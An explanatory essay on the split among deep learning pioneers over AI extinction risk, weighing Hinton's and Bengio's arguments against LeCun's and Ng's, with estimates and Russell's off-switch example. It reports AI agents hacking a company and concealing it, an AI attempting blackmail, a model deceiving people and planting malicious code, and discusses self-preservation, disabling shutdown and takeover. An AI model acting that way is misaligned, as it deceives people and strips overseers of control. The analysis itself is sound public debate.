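# The split among deep learning pioneers over AI extinction risk, and whether it marks the warnings as fringe science

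## Who are the four pioneers, and what do they disagree about?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are computer scientists who did much to develop and spread deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. They were allies for years, and as late as 2022 Hinton and LeCun both defended deep learning in interviews with the technology site VentureBeat against critics who said it had stopped progressing. In 2023 the four began to argue in public about whether AI could cause human extinction. Hinton and Bengio think the risk is serious, while LeCun and Ng think it is hugely exaggerated and that the people who keep warning about it are doing harm.

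The argument intensified again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and wrote that employees of both sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post reached 150 million views, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). Within weeks, all four pioneers had restated their positions to journalists or on their own blogs.

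### Deep learning and the people who built it

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a programmer has written out step by step. In deep learning nobody writes the instructions for the task itself. The programmer sets up an artificial neural network, a simulated web of simple computing units in layers, where each unit passes numbers to the next layer through connections of varying strength. These strengths are the network's weights. To train a network to recognise cats, the programmer feeds in the pixels of a photograph and compares the output with the right answer. An algorithm then works backward through the layers, finds how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly so that the error shrinks. After enough photographs the weights capture the patterns that separate cats from everything else. "Deep" just means that there are many layers. Since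 no engineer picks the weights by hand, engineers can build a system that works well without knowing quite how it works, a point that Michael Luck of King's College London made to Lambert (2023), in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*

Hinton started graduate work on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, when most of the field considered them a dead end. He recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* (2019) that people thought he was "just completely crazy". In 1986, he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, the working-backward step, lets a network form its own internal representations of the data. He took the paper to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who according to Lambert left the room without reading it. The field accepted his approach in 2012, when he and two students entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in labelling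 photographs, and almost halved the error rate. Google bought the company they had set up, and Hinton worked there for a decade before leaving in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 and is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto.

LeCun found Hinton through a paper that LeCun says was written in coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks. He later did postdoctoral work in Hinton's laboratory. His main contribution is the convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors to every part of an image. In the late 1980s he was the first to train one on pictures of handwritten digits. He was chief AI scientist at Meta for years, then left to start his own company, AMI Labs.

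Bengio worked alongside LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. In 2000 he published a way of representing the meaning of a word as a long list of numbers, which let networks handle text far better than before. His group later introduced a form of attention, a mechanism that became key to how deep learning systems process sequences such as sentences. *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (CBS News, 2026) describes him as the most cited scientist alive. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal, and in 2023 he decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. That decision led to LawZero, a nonprofit founded in 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design. He is also chair of the International AI Safety Report, which over 30 countries and international bodies support, and co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel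 on AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio* profile.

These three shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. ACM (2019), which gives the award, credited them with the conceptual and engineering breakthroughs that made deep networks a critical part of computing.

Ng did not share that prize, but few people have done more to put deep learning into practice. He was the founding lead of Google Brain, the team that brought deep learning into Google. In 2011 he taught an online machine learning course at Stanford to more than 100,000 students, and the online education company Coursera grew out of it. Over 8 million people have taken an AI class from him, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Andrew Ng*. He later ran a group of about 1,300 people at the Chinese search company Baidu. He now heads the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and the investment firm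 AI Fund, and remains an adjunct professor at Stanford. Because he did not make the founding discoveries, counting the split as two against two is slightly generous. Among the laureates it is two to one, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, points out that LeCun is the only one who is not deeply concerned.

On September 10, 2026, a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. He replied that 10% was not unreasonable but that the risk was very hard to estimate (董, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*). Bengio wrote the next day that AI systems are already skilled enough at hacking and persuasion to seriously harm human interests, and that things will get worse if they keep getting better at long-term planning. LeCun told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Ng told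 Bloomberg TV that the warnings are "much more science fiction than science".

### Three claims that go by one name

Part of the trouble with this debate is that people say "AI extinction risk" and mean different things by it. At least three claims are in play:

- The possibility claim: AI could, in principle, cause human extinction.
- The size claim: the chance is large enough that people should act on it.
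- The timing claim: the danger is near, a matter of years rather than generations.

A person can accept the possibility claim and reject the size claim, though not the reverse. Ng, for example, conceded in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, that he could not prove AI won't kill everyone, any more than he could prove that Earth's radio signals won't attract hostile aliens. But he sees no "plausible path" to extinction, and he offered a sample calculation that came out at one chance in ten million over a century. Constantin reports that figure as Ng's estimate of the odds, but Ng presented it as an illustration of how to build an estimate, while adding that he did think the risk "vanishingly small". LeCun holds a similar position. He has no doubt that superhuman AI will exist eventually, but in April 2023 he called an AI takeover "very, very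 low-probability" and easy to prevent.

The pioneers disagree mostly about how large the risk is. The 10% that Hinton would not call unreasonable is a million times Ng's illustrative figure of one in ten million, and it covers ten years rather than a hundred. Ordinary disagreement about how cautious to be doesn't explain a gap that large. Almost nobody would reorganise an industry over a risk of one in ten million, but almost everybody would want to if it were one in ten. In between, a person's answer depends on the downsides of acting and how much weight they give to human extinction, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to act.

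Timing is another separate question, as Hinton's history shows. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that less intelligent things have no good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he thought then that AI would not match the human brain until at least 2070, and he raised no alarm. He told Lambert that his view of the timing had changed by 2023. He had always expected AI to catch up with the brain, but not so soon.

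Much of the autumn 2026 argument was about timing alone. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0% (quoted by Revell, 2026, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, accepts that AI poses "many real risks" but rejects the idea that it will kill all humans within five years (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Both may well be right about 2030. Showing that Coxon's date is wrong would still leave open whether the risk over thirty years is large enough to act on. The best-known statement of concern, published in 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives no date. Its signers held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" (quoted in Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew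 Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*). Ng responded to this claim about the size of the risk by saying that he didn't get it.

### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

People also confuse three different outcomes. Extinction means the death of all humans. Catastrophe is a wider term that includes disasters humanity survives, such as an engineered epidemic that kills hundreds of millions. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators can no longer correct them or shut them down. This does not by itself imply any particular number of deaths.

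Any of these can occur without some of the others. A terrorist group might use a perfectly obedient AI system to help design a pathogen, which would be a catastrophe with no loss of control. Bengio's main worry in May 2023 was also misuse. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that people might exploit the new chatbots for cyberattacks and disinformation. Conversely, AI systems might permanently escape their operators and leave most people alive but no longer running the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported this as support for Coxon. Christiano's quoted words alone do not specify how many people would die.

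LeCun's critics can misread him in much the same way. In Forlini's interview, he used the phrase "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, misbehaved. The headline applied the phrase to human extinction. In one of the incidents, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blames badly designed containment and says the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do. Such an incident is a loss of control, in the sense used here, only if the operators could not stop the agents afterwards, and even then it would be far from extinction. Someone could find the incidents alarming and still dismiss the extinction warnings, or the reverse.

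European lawmakers have handled the terms more carefully than most headline writers. The EU AI Act's list of systemic risks includes help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and major accidents. Constantin points out that it also includes problems of control and models that copy themselves. Legislators who list a risk have decided that somebody should look into it, but they may still think it improbable, so Constantin goes too far when she concludes that Europe settled the argument in law before it broke out.

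### The puzzle

A fringe claim is, roughly, one that departs from a field's accepted view and that nearly all the relevant experts reject. Journalists would usually go first to the field's leaders for that rejection. But Hinton and Bengio, who shared an ACM prize with LeCun for their work on neural networks, now say that this work might lead to everyone's death. LeCun and Ng see no such danger in the same technology, and nobody can dismiss any of the four as an outsider who doesn't understand it.

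If a claim is fringe only when nearly all the relevant experts reject it, one that Hinton and Bengio support hardly seems to qualify. A number of critics still treat the extinction warnings as unscientific. Ng calls them science fiction, and Huang told CBS News that the predictions are irresponsible and have no basis in science. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable as commentators on it. LeCun was milder in 2023, when he wrote that some technology leaders were genuinely worried but that he thought they were wrong. He also posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio to show that friends can disagree about important things. By 2026 he was calling Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded".

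Calling Hinton's view science fiction is different from arguing that he is wrong, because it suggests that the view isn't worth debating.

Four famous people may not represent their field, and their colleagues may lean heavily one way. Skill at building neural networks may also carry over poorly to forecasting their effects on the world. LeCun said something close to this in 2023, when he complained that Hinton had only been thinking about the subject for a couple of months. If either point holds, a claim could be fringe even with the support of two Turing laureates.

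Whether the extinction warnings are fringe science matters because people may ignore fringe claims without examining them. A physicist can reject plans for a perpetual-motion machine without looking for the flaw, and a senator could treat the warnings the same way if they were fringe. Otherwise, the senator has to examine them or find someone who can, and may still decide that they are mistaken. Ng told the Senate forum, where Bengio also gave a statement, that Congress and the White House have limited capacity and that "sensationalist worries" may distract them from AI products that are actually risky. He added that some students now avoid the field for fear of contributing to human extinction.

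Ng's advice to the Senate fits poorly with the label "fringe science", because people don't usually ask the government to study a claim they think can be ignored. He asked for more funding for government agencies to write out AI disaster scenarios step by step, including catastrophic ones, and estimate the probability of each.

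## Why did Hinton and Bengio come to fear a catastrophe?

Hinton and Bengio both knew about the idea of AI risk before 2023. Hinton made his remark about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones in 2015. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a defence of AI safety research from a nonprofit that specialises in it, listed him among respected researchers to show that the people who took the subject seriously weren't all cranks. Bengio read a book-length case for the risk in 2019 and followed the reasoning, but carried on as before. In 2023, both men mainly changed their estimates of when AI would match people.

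### Two changes of mind

When people asked Hinton why he worked on AI, he used to quote the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, notes that Hinton no longer says this. The danger had seemed remote to him because he thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", he told the *New York Times* in an interview quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*.

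That interview appeared in May 2023, as Hinton was leaving Google. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he said he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He had long assumed that computer models were weaker than brains. Fortune (2023) reported that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought the models were very close to overtaking people.

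Bengio took longer than Hinton to change his mind, and he has described the process in more detail. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he recalled that human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away". The networks in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current methods, so designing safety mechanisms for it looked premature. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that AI systems may act on goals that differ from what people intended. Bengio says he understood this intellectually but kept "looking the other way".

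When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it worked. Then GPT-4 reasoned visibly better, probably because of more computing power and longer training or better data rather than a new design principle. This affected him more than it might have affected someone else, because he had argued in his own papers that deep learning lacked the ingredients for deliberate reasoning and had spent over two years on a method that might supply them. If scale alone was closing part of the gap, and his method or a rival's could close the rest, human-level AI might be a few years away. He then read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

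Scientists ordinarily update when a prediction fails, as happened here, but Bengio also gives a psychological explanation for the years when he did nothing. In an open letter that the newsletter Transformer published on October 8, 2026, Bengio (2026) says he fell into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he hadn't taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might "not have a life in 10, 20 years".

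A sceptic could reply that if attachment to his work once biased Bengio towards calm, love for a grandchild may now bias him towards alarm. Bengio largely accepts this. He wrote in 2023 that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking, and he asked people on both sides to examine their motives. His confession helps to explain how an able researcher can ignore an argument for years, but it does not show whether the argument is sound.

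### Hinton's argument

Hinton's argument starts with hardware, in his own summary of a talk he gave at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on May 25, 2023 (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). Engineers design digital computers so that the same program runs identically on different machines. They can therefore run many copies of one network, show each copy different data, and average the resulting changes to their weights, so that every copy has what all of them learned.

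People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. A person's knowledge is stored in connections specific to that person's brain, and it dies with them. They can pass some of it on by teaching, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Bengio says that speech carries about 39 bits per second, while computers can exchange trillions of model parameters.

All of that is observation, since engineers were already training large networks this way in 2023. From this, Hinton offers the conjecture that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology and may soon be much more intelligent than people. Sharing weights explains well how a model could come to know more than any human, but knowing more is different from planning or reasoning better. Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that GPT-4 and similar models knew a thousand times as much as a person,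 which is more a figure of speech than a measurement. He added that they did so with far fewer connections than a brain, which has roughly 100 trillion according to TIME.

Hinton now has some first-hand experience of AI reasoning. In a podcast interview of October 6, 2026, he described taking a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm to OpenAI's GPT. He said it designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes, work that would once have taken a week. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the interview, *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), picking the problem and interpreting the results still depended on his decades of research.

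A very capable AI agent would have to break its goal into subgoals, and some subgoals help with almost any goal. At the 2023 conference, Hinton said a system would quickly work out that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", and that people would be in trouble if systems got carried away with seeking control.

This part of the argument combines claims of different strength. Agents have been observed to form subgoals, and Hinton pointed out that some versions of ChatGPT could already do so. The claim that control is useful for most goals is close to common sense, but the evidence for it comes from people and organisations, so applying it to AI relies on an analogy. Most of the argument depends on the conjecture that a capable system would pursue control against its operators' wishes.

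Hinton gave a fuller version to the *Atlantic* in September 2026, which Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In his example, somebody tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live in a better world, so they probably didn't intend that. On Hinton's account, greater intelligence therefore prevents the crudest kind of misunderstanding. But a system may understand what people want and still put the goal it was given first. It might often take control away from people, he said, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

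That scenario is a loss of control, and nobody has to die in it. In Hinton's account, it leads to extinction only if the system also treats humans as an obstacle worth removing. He tends to put this step conditionally. In November 2026 he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that a superintelligent AI could easily get rid of people "if it saw us as an obstacle". He has also speculated that such an AI might keep humans for a while to run the power stations.

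He cites the Hugging Face hack as evidence. Researchers had told AI agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and the agents found a way to collaborate and then concealed what they had done. He also mentions cases in which an AI tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened its task. These observations support the conjecture about control, since the systems deceived people while doing tasks people had given them, but they give much less support to the step from control to extinction.

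Hinton's remark about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones is an analogy. It covers few cases, and the ones that come to mind involve creatures that evolved with their own drives and were not designed to serve the less intelligent party. Babies do get much of what they want from their parents, but only because parents evolved to care for them. This exception suggests that a gap in intelligence need not be fatal if the more intelligent side has the right motives.

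Many people also wonder how software without a body could hurt anyone. Hinton mostly points to persuasion. He said in 2023 that models learn manipulation from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote", and that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in 2026 he added cyberattacks and, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (箫雨, 2026), a lethal virus that AI might develop. Humans have done smaller versions of all this, but the claim that an AI could do it on a scale that kills everyone is conjecture.

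### Bengio's premises

Bengio set out his case almost like a proof. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which he published in May 2023, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. That is wider than extinction. His main premises are roughly these:

- Machines can in principle reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines.
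- A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, since it could copy itself, pool the experience of the copies and read the whole internet.
- Engineers already know how to train goal-directed systems, so once they know how to build superhuman AI they could build one that pursues goals.
- Such a system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals guaranteed respect for human well-being, and nobody has worked out how to provide that guarantee.

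Bengio says scientists generally agree that brains are biological machines, and this is about as well established as anything in the argument. Getting from there to intelligent computers also requires the philosophical assumption that intelligence consists of computations that don't depend on what carries them out. His second premise is Hinton's hardware argument, with the same mix of observation and conjecture. Goal-directed training and the lack of a guarantee are both observations, although a critic can reply to the latter that engineers rarely have guarantees for machines that nobody has built.

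Hinton commented on a draft of the essay, and Bengio later cited Hinton's Cambridge talk as a source on the advantages of digital hardware. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

Every premise on the list is about what *could* happen. Together they imply that a catastrophe is possible, which Ng doesn't contest. To show that the risk is large, Bengio also has to explain why someone would build a rogue AI, and he suggests several ways this could happen.

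The simplest route to catastrophe is malice. If the recipe for a dangerous system became public, one or a few genocidal people might be enough to cause one. Building a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, whereas anyone can download software. Bengio notes that users had found ways around ChatGPT's safety restrictions within months. That observation concerns current systems, and a genocidal user with a superhuman system is a conjecture, but it assumes nothing strange about the AI itself.

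The risk of accidents is harder to explain. Bengio imagines asking an AI to fix climate change and getting a virus that decimates the population, because the instructions never made clear what counted as harm. This is a thought experiment, and Hinton's remark about "really smart" systems weakens it. Bengio's comparison with corporations is stronger. Society wants companies to provide useful goods without doing harm, but it can't write that down precisely, so it tells them to make a profit within the law. Some then find loopholes or lobby to change the law. The analogy shows that an intelligent agent can understand what people want and still exploit the gap between that and its instructions. It also shows that societies survive such agents, at least when humans staff them.

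Bengio also worries about competition. Companies and armies may give AI systems more autonomy because autonomous systems perform better, and rivals will copy whatever works. He likens this to natural selection. The competition is real, but the idea that it will favour systems that resist control is a conjecture.

An obvious weakness in the case is that defenders against a rogue system would have powerful AI too. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio agreed that good AI systems could help with defence, for example by detecting pathogens, but replied that people would first need systems they could trust. He worries most about a sudden jump, in which somebody finds an improvement that puts one system far ahead of all the others. Much therefore depends on speed, because defenders can keep up if capabilities spread gradually but may not get the chance if one developer leaps ahead.

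After the summer of 2026, Bengio could point to incidents as well as thought experiments. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 11), he attributed the incidents to the way developers train models. A model first learns to imitate human writing. Then reinforcement learning, or trial and error, makes behaviour that scores well more likely. The resulting model behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, and staying in operation or gaining control helps with almost any goal. He warns that words like "seek" are shorthand for this mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.

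Bengio calls these explanations hypotheses, and he offers another: self-preservation is everywhere in human writing, so a model may simply have learned it by imitation. The incidents he describes seem to fit either explanation, but the two lead to different forecasts. Different text or a bit more training might correct behaviour copied from text, but behaviour that follows from the pursuit of goals should get worse as systems become better at pursuing them. Bengio thinks this could happen unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

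### Their estimates, 2023 to 2026

Six months before Ng asked the Senate forum for step-by-step risk estimates, Bengio had published a template for one. His FAQ invites readers to assign probabilities to four statements, all on the assumption that society and its regulations don't change much:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
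- *B*: given *A*, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- *C*: given *A*, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: even then, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if they are independent. With made-up values of 50% for *A*, 10% for *B*, 50% for *C* and 90% for *D*, the result is a little under 3%. If *D*, the confidence in defences, is lowered to 50%, the result rises to about 14%. If *D* is raised to 99.9%, the result drops to about 0.03%. Two people who agree about the technology and human wickedness can therefore reach estimates hundreds of times apart because one of them trusts the defences. The formula only estimates the chance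 of catastrophe, so estimating the chance of extinction would require another factor.

Bengio asked readers to supply the numbers, and his own estimates in 2023 were about timing. In June he gave a 95% confidence interval of "5 to 20 years" for superhuman intelligence, having previously thought it would take 20 to 100 years. In August he expected human-level AI in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". He kept the same range while slightly changing both his confidence and what he was predicting, which suggests an informed hunch more than a calculation. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* later relayed a journalist's account in which Bengio placed catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away.

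By the autumn of 2026, Bengio was talking about the present. In mid-September he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). On September 23, he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the dangers were "real and imminent", while allowing that the future "remains uncertain and debated". In his October 8 letter he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", and in November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers". He gave no probability in any of these statements. The October sentence also can't be taken as a literal rule, since nearly every powerful technology carries some risk of catastrophe.

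Hinton has been more willing to give numbers, though not at first. When CBS asked him in March 2023 about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (Smithsonian Magazine, *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*). He later put the chance at 10% to 20% over the coming decades, a figure that Constantin (2026) repeats in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* without saying when Hinton first gave it. Hinton has also said that his public estimate is lower than his private one.

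On *Newsnight* on September 9, 2026, Hinton gave an estimate for only the next ten years. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026). He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it was perhaps ten or less.

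In a *Guardian* interview published on October 13, he said that people are "creating alien beings" and have "only a couple of years to adapt". A week earlier he had told the podcast that there might be one or two years left to prepare. Both figures refer to the time left to prepare, not to when extinction would happen.

In the *Guardian* interview, Hinton also defended his 10% estimate, which Huang had attacked as unscientific. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. The analogy is about how to respond to a risk, so it can't show that the risk is 10%. It also ignores how badly the passengers might want to reach their destination.

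On October 21, *El País* ran an interview by Alpañés under a headline that quotes Hinton as saying there is "a 1% chance it will destroy us". Six weeks earlier he had dismissed that number as silly. He may have had a different period or scenario in mind, but "destroy us" sounds, if anything, broader than killing everyone. In November he told Kennedy there was "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity. It's hard to treat any of these estimates as a measurement, and Hinton doesn't ask anyone to. His view that the risk is too large to ignore stays constant, and even 1% is a hundred thousand times Ng's illustrative figure.

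### What each proposes

In May 2023 Hinton had no remedy to offer, telling the conference, "I wish I had a nice, simple solution." He has since decided that researchers should aim to make AI care about people. In Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he says that perhaps humans can keep smarter systems "caring much more about people than they care about themselves", then adds, "But maybe not." This would address his worry about control, because a system that cared about people could be far more intelligent than they are without being a threat. But he offers no method for achieving it, and reliably making an AI care about people would require solving the problem that Bengio says nobody has solved.

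Hinton wants governments to make AI companies prove that a product is safe before they release it, as drug companies must, with independent evaluators checking the evidence. On September 16, 2026, he briefed US senators behind closed doors and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He told the *Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In the October podcast he said that AI won't stop, and that people shouldn't refuse to use it, because it is too valuable in medicine, science and education. By November, though, Kennedy was placing him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly, which seems to conflict with his remark about brakes.

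Bengio would rather build AI that explains and predicts but doesn't act on goals of its own. He wrote in May 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would have "no agency at all", only a scientific understanding of the world. He now calls this Scientist AI, and he hopes it may eventually lead to safe agents too. His nonprofit LawZero is working on it with CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

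Bengio's Scientist AI design removes one premise of his own argument, that the system pursues goals. But in 2023 he described how easily programmers could turn a chatbot into an agent, as the program Auto-GPT had done with OpenAI's models. Somebody might do the same to a Scientist AI, and other companies could still build agents of their own. So his plan also needs regulation. At the Security Council he asked governments to license the most advanced AI, require liability insurance, and make developers show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy.

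In an October letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work, Bengio urges anyone who truly prioritises safety to leave the frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. He argues that safety teams there aren't slowing the race enough because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, and says he isn't judging those who stay. He also uses the letter to recruit, writing that LawZero and groups like it lack time "and people like you".

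An employee could accept all of Bengio's premises and still turn him down. If the race will go on regardless, less cautious people may build the same systems once the most cautious staff leave. Coxon told *Time* that many of his former colleagues felt something like this, having accepted that the race was happening and decided the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio quotes the passage in his letter as an example of fatalism.

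## Why do LeCun and Ng dismiss the warnings, and what is the reply?

LeCun and Ng reach nearly the same conclusion by different arguments, and someone could accept one argument and reject the other. LeCun's is about engineering. He thinks today's AI systems are too limited to take over anything, and that people will be able to make more capable ones safe when they come. Ng says much less about how the systems work. He has looked for a plausible way for AI to cause human extinction and hasn't found one, and he suspects that many of the people who describe such scenarios benefit from doing so.

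### What language models lack

On October 12, 2026, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software development, AI does little more than repeat what people already know (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*).

LeCun has long criticized large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and he thinks text leaves out most of what a small child knows about the physical world, such as what happens when you let go of a cup. He wants AI to have a world model, an internal simulation for predicting the results of its actions before it takes them. He said in Seoul that robots need something like this to do things nobody has trained them to do. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s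 completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry.

If LeCun is right, this limitation affects extinction risk as well as robotics, because a system that can't predict the results of its actions could hardly plan a takeover against people trying to stop it.

Mathematics and software are large exceptions, though. A system that proves an open problem can't be replaying the proof from its training data, so it is doing something LeCun's description doesn't cover. Software is also the skill that matters most in a cyberattack. By the autumn of 2026 there were examples from outside both fields. Ma mentions Anthropic's announcement that its Claude AI had helped to discover a new enzyme system with properties similar to those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, though the word "helped" doesn't make clear how much of the work was Claude's. In August,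 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code. Nobody had prompted it to do so, according to Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*. Deceiving people requires at least a rough idea of how they will react.

LeCun's argument is stronger about the physical world, since the two incidents and the proofs all involve work on computers. But most of the routes to catastrophe that Hinton describes also depend on computers, or on people whom an AI has persuaded. Bengio made a related point in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he submitted to the same Senate forum as Ng. He wrote that an AI could do badly at other tasks and still be very dangerous if it knew how to design a deadly virus that spreads easily.

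The argument also applies only to present systems, and LeCun expects AI to change. Bengio told the forum that all three Turing laureates put human-level AI between a few years and a few decades away. If AMI Labs or a competitor builds the missing world model, the limits LeCun describes will be gone, and his case will depend on whether the new systems are safe.

### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun thinks people who fear a takeover are confusing intelligence with ambition. In a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people evolved an urge to dominate because their survival depended on competing with others. AI didn't evolve this way, so they argued that it won't have the urge unless somebody builds it in.

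Bengio replies that an AI could be dangerous without wanting power for its own sake. He told the Senate that AI systems could end up with harmful goals for many reasons, none of which need involve "hating" humans. In a 2019 online debate with LeCun, Stuart Russell, whose book had set out the case for Bengio, imagined a robot with the sole goal of fetching coffee, in a world where a person might switch it off before it gets there.

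Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. A robot that maximises its score will therefore disable the switch if it can, even though it has no survival instinct and no interest in power.

LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a robot that goal and nothing else, and that a sensible one would add a penalty for interfering with people. If the penalty for disabling the switch is greater than 0.05, the robot will leave the switch alone, even though someone might then turn it off.

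Russell is right that a coffee robot could resist people without any urge to dominate them, and LeCun is right that a well-designed penalty would prevent this. They disagree about how hard it is to write such a penalty for a much more capable system. That system could also keep itself running by talking the person out of using the switch or by copying itself to another machine, and the engineer would have to anticipate these too. Bengio thinks nobody knows how to do this reliably, while LeCun regards it as ordinary engineering.

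### Guardrails and jet engines

LeCun has at least sketched how he would do it. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that uses its world model to predict where several possible sequences of actions lead, then picks the one with the lowest predicted penalty. Engineers would set part of the penalty by hand, and the system could not change that part by learning. A guardrail would be a very high fixed penalty on outcomes people don't want.

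In LeCun's design, engineers at least know which objectives they wrote, which is a real advantage over training a language model with rewards and penalties. Bengio pointed out to the Senate that developers who train models with rewards and penalties can't verify which goals the process has embedded. A system might, for example, come to treat the reward as its goal and take control from its operators to keep rewarding itself.

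Engineers would still have to connect a hardwired objective to the world. A fixed cost on "harming a person" only works if the system recognises harm when its world model predicts it, and the system has to learn that from data, with the usual errors. Because it searches for low-cost plans, it would also tend to find harmful ones that the cost fails to register. Engineers may be able to solve this, but hardwiring the objective doesn't solve it.

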